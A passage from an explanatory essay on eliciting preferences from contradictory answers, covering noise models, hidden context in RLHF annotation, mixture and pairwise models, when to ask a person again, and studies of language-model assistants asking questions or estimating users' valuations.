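| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.186 × 1.25 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 | 0.96 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.195 × 1 | 0.20 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.186 × 1.25 | 0.23 |

A person prefers A to B and D to C. Both choices follow from one fixed rule, but no set of utilities can produce both under expected utility.

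Methods that correct for error can hide a mistake in the model. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an analyst who allowed for evaluation errors of up to 0.0052 would keep the client's true value function, but would treat her choice as a mistake and never learn that she weights probabilities. An analyst can look for this problem by checking what the answers treated as errors have in common. If most of them involve a guaranteed payoff or a possible loss, the problem is more likely to be in the model than in the client's answers.

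A richer formula can still make wrong predictions. The rank-dependent utility model also weights probabilities, but it does not weight gains and losses separately. Zhang and colleagues show that it wrongly predicts that the same client would accept a bet with a 60% chance of losing $25 and a 40% chance of winning $25.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

A model can predict every answer a person gives without showing which answers are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can show this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

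For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. The same conduct therefore fits very different people:

- someone who wants to do exactly what she does and is good at getting what she wants
- someone who wants nothing in particular and acts from habit
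- someone who wants the opposite and gets it wrong every time

Watching her for longer would not help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description also fails to rule out the last two, far-fetched as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. By that measure, descriptions like these are among the simplest available, and a realistic account of a person's wants and biases is more complicated. Reversing both her wants and the way she pursues them adds almost nothing to the length of a realistic account. This part of the argument is less formal than the proof, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

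If a client picks A over B eight times out of ten, she may prefer A and err 20% of the time, or prefer B and err 80% of the time. Both explanations predict her answers equally well. The Bradley-Terry model excludes the second explanation only because it assumes that people choose the option they prefer more often than not.

Few people would dispute that assumption, and pointing this out is the natural reply to the proof. An analyst who accepts it can infer a client's preference from the majority of their answers to any one question. Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny this. They call such premises "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share many of them, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Their result shows that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the answers.

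But modest assumptions do not settle every case. For the client with the 70% circle, the same assumption implies that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the analyst also assumes that real preferences are transitive, at least one of those majorities must reflect a bias, but the analyst cannot tell from her answers which one.

Evidence from outside the disputed choices can narrow the possibilities further. If a client overlooks small probabilities in a task with a known right answer, she may well be overlooking them in her investments too. One of the tests that Bernheim and colleagues compared uses this idea. Researchers can also model particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They found that a model with only random error can give a badly wrong estimate of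 someone's preferences when she repeats the same mistake, because it counts the repetition as evidence of what she wants.

The client's own account of her errors is also evidence. But it is behaviour that the analyst has to interpret, like her answers, and it helps only if the analyst assumes that she usually understands her own mistakes. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended choices they had never made, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

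### Answers that people give for different reasons

Answers pooled from many people can contradict each other even when nobody has made an error. Suppose a third of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With enough labels, the circle test would reject Bradley-Terry even though each annotator is consistent.

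*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions she had. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, annotators looked for the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others.

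They prove that a single-score Bradley-Terry model then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up. This result matches how the model fits one client's answers, where only each option's total number of wins matters.

The result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

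| Reply | Share of wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B and A to C. If nobody had written reply C, A would have come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If the majority here claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

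A Borda count also ignores how much each answer matters to the person who gives it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users gain one point from the omission and 20% lose ten. Users are then 1.2 points worse off on average, but the comparisons show only that 80% prefer leaving the grant out.

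Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range can mean that a hidden factor is affecting the answers. In their experiments with HH-RLHF, this method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without information about which instructions the annotators had followed.

Random error is a form of hidden context, because a passing mood or lapse of attention affects the answer but is missing from the input. Error and disagreement therefore look the same in pooled answers, but asking the same people again can tell them apart. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between two replies. If they belong to two settled camps, each should give the same answer when asked again. If each instead picks at random, choosing the first reply 60% of the time, only 52% should repeat their answer.

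Developers have begun to publish more of the information needed to tell random error from a settled preference. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated AI replies, at first gave only the average of several annotators' scores. An average of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3 or that half gave a 1 and half a 5. A later release includes the individual annotations, and the paper urges other developers to publish theirs.

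The extent of disagreement varies widely. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), many people rated alternative answers to open-ended questions. They largely agreed on some pairs, while on others their votes were spread almost evenly over all the ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also reports large differences in disagreement between four datasets. It turns votes into a "soft" label by counting each tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie become 70% for A. In one of the four datasets, though, the voters are ten reward models, and their disagreements may be weak evidence of how people disagree.

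A developer needs at least two labels on a pair to see any disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard every pair with a single label from one of its datasets to measure it. Even two labels often miss disagreement. If 70% of people prefer one reply, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 58% of the time, and the pair will then look unanimous.

Some developers try to keep conflicting preferences out of the data instead. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led the models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Describing the preference behind each pair in advance helped the developers avoid such conflicts. This makes the labels easier to learn from, but a model trained on them can learn less about where people differ.

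### Models that keep the pattern

An analyst who believes that a contradiction is real can use a model that preserves it. A mixture model assumes several groups of people, each with its own scores. If group *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the population, then

P(A over B) = sum over all groups of *w*ₖ · σ(*V*ₖ(A) − *V*ₖ(B))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Three groups, each with widely spaced scores, can reproduce the pooled circle almost exactly. The same model can describe one person who judges by different standards on different days.

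Fitting a mixture takes more data than fitting a single set of scores, and the analyst has to decide how many groups to allow. The analyst often can't identify the groups from pairwise percentages alone. If answers split evenly on every pair of options A, B and C, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. To tell these apart, the analyst needs several answers from each person.

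Some circles also can't come from any mixture of rankings. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 2 under any mixture, so they can't all exceed two-thirds. The client with the 70% circle is just over that limit, though ten answers per pair are far too few to distinguish 70% from 67%. The tenant who always takes the flat that is better on more counts is well over it.

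For her, the analyst needs a general pairwise preference model, which estimates a probability for each pair directly instead of deriving it from separate scores. The only requirement is that the chances of A over B and B over A add up to 1. One way to build such a model is to give each option a position (*x*, *y*) on a plane as well as a score:

P(A over B) = σ(*V*(A) − *V*(B) + *x*(A)*y*(B) − *y*(A)*x*(B))

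Swapping A and B reverses the sign of everything in the brackets, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the three options have equal scores and sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each one unit from the centre, the extra term is about 0.87 for each step round the triangle, and each option beats the next 70% of the time.

A model that can represent real circles can also fit accidental ones. With 50 options, a model with a free probability for every pair has 1,225 numbers to estimate, while Bradley-Terry has only the 49 gaps between scores. The free-probability model also can't predict the choice in a pair that nobody has compared. The version with positions on a plane can, but only if the pattern it has learned isn't due to chance.

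More seriously, the model may no longer identify a best option. Whichever option an agent picks for the client with the 70% circle, she would usually prefer another, so the agent needs a further rule. Choosing the option with the most wins doesn't help, because all three tie. If the agent picked at random with equal chances, no fixed option would beat the random pick more than half the time. But the client might reasonably object to having her flat chosen by lot, and once she saw the result she would usually want to swap.

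The agent could also compare two options, keep the one she usually prefers and compare it with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons makes the choice for her.

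## Deciding which contradictions to take back to the person

An analyst can combine the two methods by using a noise model for the contradictions that make little difference to the decision and asking the client to resolve the rest.

### Fitting first, then asking

In 1978 Melvin Novick and Dennis Lindley proposed a procedure for cases where two methods of questioning give different utility curves for the same person. As Brown and Lindley describe it, the analyst fits a third curve to those two by least squares and shows it to the client. The client checks whether it seems plausible, which brings to mind things she hadn't considered before, and changes the curve accordingly.

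Suppose one method puts a person's utility for a $50,000 salary at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.8, on a scale where $20,000 is 0 and $100,000 is 1. The fitted curve passes through about 0.7. This implies that she would give up a certain $50,000 for a gamble between $100,000 and $20,000 if the chance of $100,000 were above 70%, and she can say whether that is true.

The analyst could instead just ask her to revise her answers. But Novick, Chuang and Dekeyrel (1979) say in *Local and Regional Coherence Utility Assessment Procedures* that people find it hard to adjust their answers without help, and that each type of question may have its own bias.

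They describe two smaller procedures that show the client what her answers imply before she has answered many questions. Both use gambles on a student's grade average. In "regional coherence", the client answers two questions and sees what her answers imply for two more. Suppose she finds a certain average of 1.0 as good as an even chance of 1.5 or 0.5, and a certain 1.5 as good as a 60% chance of 2.0 and a 40% chance of 1.0. If 0.5 has a utility of 0 and 2.0 has a utility of 1, her answers give 1.0 a utility of 0.375 and 1.5 a utility of 0.75. She should therefore find a certain 1.5 as good as a 75% chance of 2.0 and a 25% chance of 0.5. If she doesn't, she changes her answers two at a time until all four comparisons seem right.

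"Local coherence" starts from a single answer. In one example, a student finds a guaranteed 3.0 as good as a 75% chance of 4.0 and a 25% chance of 1.0. Under expected utility, she should then find a 25% chance of 3.0 as good as a 19% chance of 4.0, with 1.0 otherwise in both cases. If the second comparison seems wrong to her, she changes her first answer and looks at both comparisons again.

Only the first comparison includes a certain outcome, so the procedure can expose a tendency to overvalue certainty. But a student with a good reason to value certainty may find that no answer makes both comparisons seem right, and the procedure doesn't let her keep both views.

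Novick and colleagues, who had not yet run the experiment, estimated an 80% chance that both procedures would be useful and largely remove anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. A fitted curve could itself become an anchor, so a client's acceptance of it is weak evidence that it matches what she wants.

A client may find it easier to judge decisions than curves. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, imagines a buyer who sorts 14 cars into Good and Bad using five criteria. Under the model, a car is Good if it reaches an acceptable level on enough of the criteria, and a very good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. If the buyer can't answer every question, software finds a version of the model that fits her answers so far and uses it to sort example cars. She accepts some results and rejects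 others, and the software refits the model.

Ersek Uyanık designed this procedure for missing answers, not contradictory ones, and did not test it on real buyers. It could also handle contradictions if the software used a model that allows for error. The buyer would then see what the repaired answers mean for actual cars.

The thesis also suggests keeping two versions of the model, one strict and one lenient, and showing the buyer only the cars that the two versions classify differently. In the example, the buyer accepts a car at €17,875 but not at €18,250. None of the 14 cars has a price between those figures, so the analyst can stop asking about price.

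Other questions test the model itself. One car is Bad because it does poorly on both measures of performance, although its price is acceptable. The analyst asks whether it would become Good if the price fell to €13,841. If the buyer says yes, she is trading price against performance, which the model doesn't allow, so the analyst should question the model before her answers.

### When a question is worth asking

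Asking again takes up the client's time, so the analyst should do it only when her answer could change the decision. Suppose a noise model gives option A a 60% chance of being better for her than option B. Suppose also that a wrong choice means a loss of 10 and asking her again means a loss of 1, in the same units. Without asking, the analyst picks A and has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

If her new answer has an 80% chance of being right, the analyst should follow it whichever option she names. The expected loss falls to 2, or 3 including the burden of asking, so the question is worthwhile.

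Now suppose the question is confusing, so that her answer has only a 55% chance of being right. If she says B, the probability that B is better rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.55)/(0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 45%

A is still the better bet. Since neither answer would change the choice, asking only adds to the cost.

| Chance that the new answer is right | Could it change the choice? | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with asking, including its cost | Ask? |
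|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | No | 4 | 5 | No |
| 65% | Yes | 4 | 4.5 | No |
| 80% | Yes | 4 | 3 | Yes |

In general, let *q* be the model's confidence in the leading option, *a* the accuracy of a new answer, *L* the loss from a wrong choice and *c* the cost of asking. With two options, the analyst should ask if

(*a* − *q*)*L* > *c*

In this example, a new answer that will guide only one decision must be more than 70% accurate to be worth asking for. The requirement is lower if it will guide several. An answer that is 65% accurate saves 0.5 per decision, so it is worth asking for if it will guide at least three.

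Accuracy is the hardest number to estimate. Repeating a question can reveal random slips, but someone who overprices long shots will probably do so again, so the analyst should ask differently. The formula also assumes that one option was already better for the client before the analyst asked, which may not be true if she forms her preference while answering.

Wang and colleagues instead look several questions ahead to choose those that should most reduce uncertainty about the client's value function. This is useful if the analyst doesn't yet know which decisions the function will guide. For a single decision, it can lead to questions whose answers wouldn't change that decision.

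### How to put the contradiction to the person

A question about a contradiction should not suggest that the client has done something wrong or that her answers ought to match. An analyst might write, "On Monday you chose the bond fund, and on Thursday you chose the share fund. You can change either answer, both or neither." Calling the answers "inconsistent" would push her towards making them agree.

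The analyst should copy both answers from the record, because people sometimes defend answers they never gave. Neither answer should carry a label such as "error" or "recommended", even if one is much more likely under the noise model. The analyst should also randomise the order in which the two answers appear. If the latest answer always comes last, the analyst can't tell whether the client prefers it or just tends to pick the last thing she reads.

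If the client keeps both answers, the analyst should ask what differs between the two situations. The client may have needed the money sooner on Monday than on Thursday. In that case, neither answer was a mistake, and the model needs to include when she will need the money.

The analyst should also show the person some consistent answers, with the same invitation to revise. If she changes one in five of the consistent answers and one in four of the contradictory ones, most of her revisions may have nothing to do with the contradictions.

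For an important decision, the analyst should wait a few days before asking for a final answer, to see whether the revision lasts. If the decision can't wait, the analyst can at least treat the revised answer as provisional.

The original answers should stay on record because they are evidence. Suppose the analyst has no prior view and thinks first answers are right 75% of the time and considered ones 90% of the time. The client first picks A, then picks B after reconsidering. If her errors are independent, her first answer favours A by 3 to 1 and her second favours B by 9 to 1. Together they favour B by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An analyst who had overwritten the first answer would put the probability of B at 90%.

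These precautions address weaknesses in earlier experiments, but that doesn't prove they lead to better decisions. They also require the client to look at more answers and come back later. For a small purchase, that extra effort may outweigh anything a better answer could save.

### Letting a language model ask

An AI assistant that receives contradictory instructions can follow one of them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested this by inserting a conflicting preference into a conversation before the user's original one. Models followed the original preference more closely than when the inserted one didn't conflict with it. Following the later preference is right if the user has changed her mind, but not if her latest statement was a slip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the conflicting preferences, so there was no user to ask which one she meant.

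An assistant that asks questions has to decide when to stop. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing an apartment when one preference is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on that preference, it should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, learning more about preferences won't help, so the assistant should suggest relaxing a limit.

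The tasks concern missing preferences, but the rule also applies to contradictions, since they leave more than one preference possible. Unlike the value-of-information rule, it doesn't account for how likely each possibility is or the burden of answering a question. An assistant following it would ask even if one possibility had only a 1% chance of being true.

Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 tasks. Half required an action, and the other half required a question or a relaxed limit. GPT-6 Astra gave the wrong kind of response in 303 of the 2,160 tasks where it should have acted, but in only 18 of the others. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 errors where it should have acted and 83 in the other tasks.

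The instructions caused part of the problem. In a separate set of 540 matched pairs, each with one task that called for action and one that did not, Astra classified both tasks correctly in 77% of pairs. When the prompt stated what the response had to contain, the figure rose to 98%. The benchmark had no human users, so it didn't test whether people would have given useful answers to the questions.

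Asking can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options that listed a benefit and a drawback. Everyone completed three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement the person had been given.

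In the smart lock task, for example, one requirement was installation within a week. The assistant might ask the user whether she wanted to install the lock herself or have someone else do it. It could follow her answer and still recommend an installation date that was too late.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in one that no question had. Most participants had said they always or often check details when they use AI.

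The questions may not be the only reason people accepted more recommendations. The assistant also tailored the recommendations to the answers, so they may have been a better fit. Zheng and colleagues also studied unstated preferences rather than contradictory ones, and someone who has just seen that her own answers clash might check more carefully.

Still, asking may make the user less attentive, and the value-of-information rule should include that possible loss. Suppose, again for illustration, that the assistant makes a separate mistake in one case in five, with a loss of 10 if the user misses it, and that asking a question lowers the user's chance of noticing it from 60% to 40%. Asking then adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 to the expected loss. In the earlier example, the total with asking would rise from 3 to 3.4, which is still below 4. An assistant can limit this added loss by listing the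 user's requirements beside its recommendation and showing whether the recommendation meets each one.

### Letting a language model answer

Some systems avoid questioning the person by having a language model answer for her. She describes what she wants in her own words, and the model estimates, for instance, how much she would pay for a particular flight. Other software then fits a utility function to the estimates.

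The estimates can contradict each other too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six language models on flights, apartments and hotels. They gave each model short descriptions of a user's preferences. In some questions, the model estimated the most the user would pay for an item. In others, it was given two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

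Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y. If the tickets cost $300 and $350, X is worth $100 more to her than its price and Y is worth $150 more. A direct comparison by the same model should therefore show that she would be indifferent if Y cost $50 more. If it shows instead that Y would have to be $20 cheaper, the direct comparison favours X, although the separate estimates favour Y.

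Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers, which should have cancelled out most of the random variation. They then compared the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers. The table shows how many pairs gave clearly different values and how many clearly favoured different offers. The last two columns show the typical error left after fitting the best possible set of values, as a percentage of the average price.

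| Model | Different values (of 48) | Different offer favoured (of 48) | Remaining error, flights | Remaining error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 44.9% |

Most of the discrepancies did not reverse the choice, but they were too persistent for a noise model to average out. The answer depends on how the question is asked, as it does when people price a long shot above a bet they prefer. Qwen had the fewest clear differences but the largest remaining error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes a real discrepancy harder to detect.

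The study used no human data, so it can't show which of a model's two answers is closer to what a person would say, or whether people would contradict themselves less. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she spends, which may be wrong if she has a tight budget. Ford and colleagues suggest that designers choose a more consistent model and check its judgments against real people's. The second matters more, because a model can be consistent and still get the user's preferences wrong.

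The low cost of questioning a language model isn't enough to justify doing it for small decisions, because the value-of-information rule also depends on how accurate the answers are. A designer can learn that only by putting the same questions to people. Asking the model to reconcile its own answers would make them consistent but add nothing the user has said. A designer could instead use the model's contradictions to decide what to ask her. If the model's two sets of answers favour different flights, her description may not have settled that choice, and the designer can ask her about those two flights directly.
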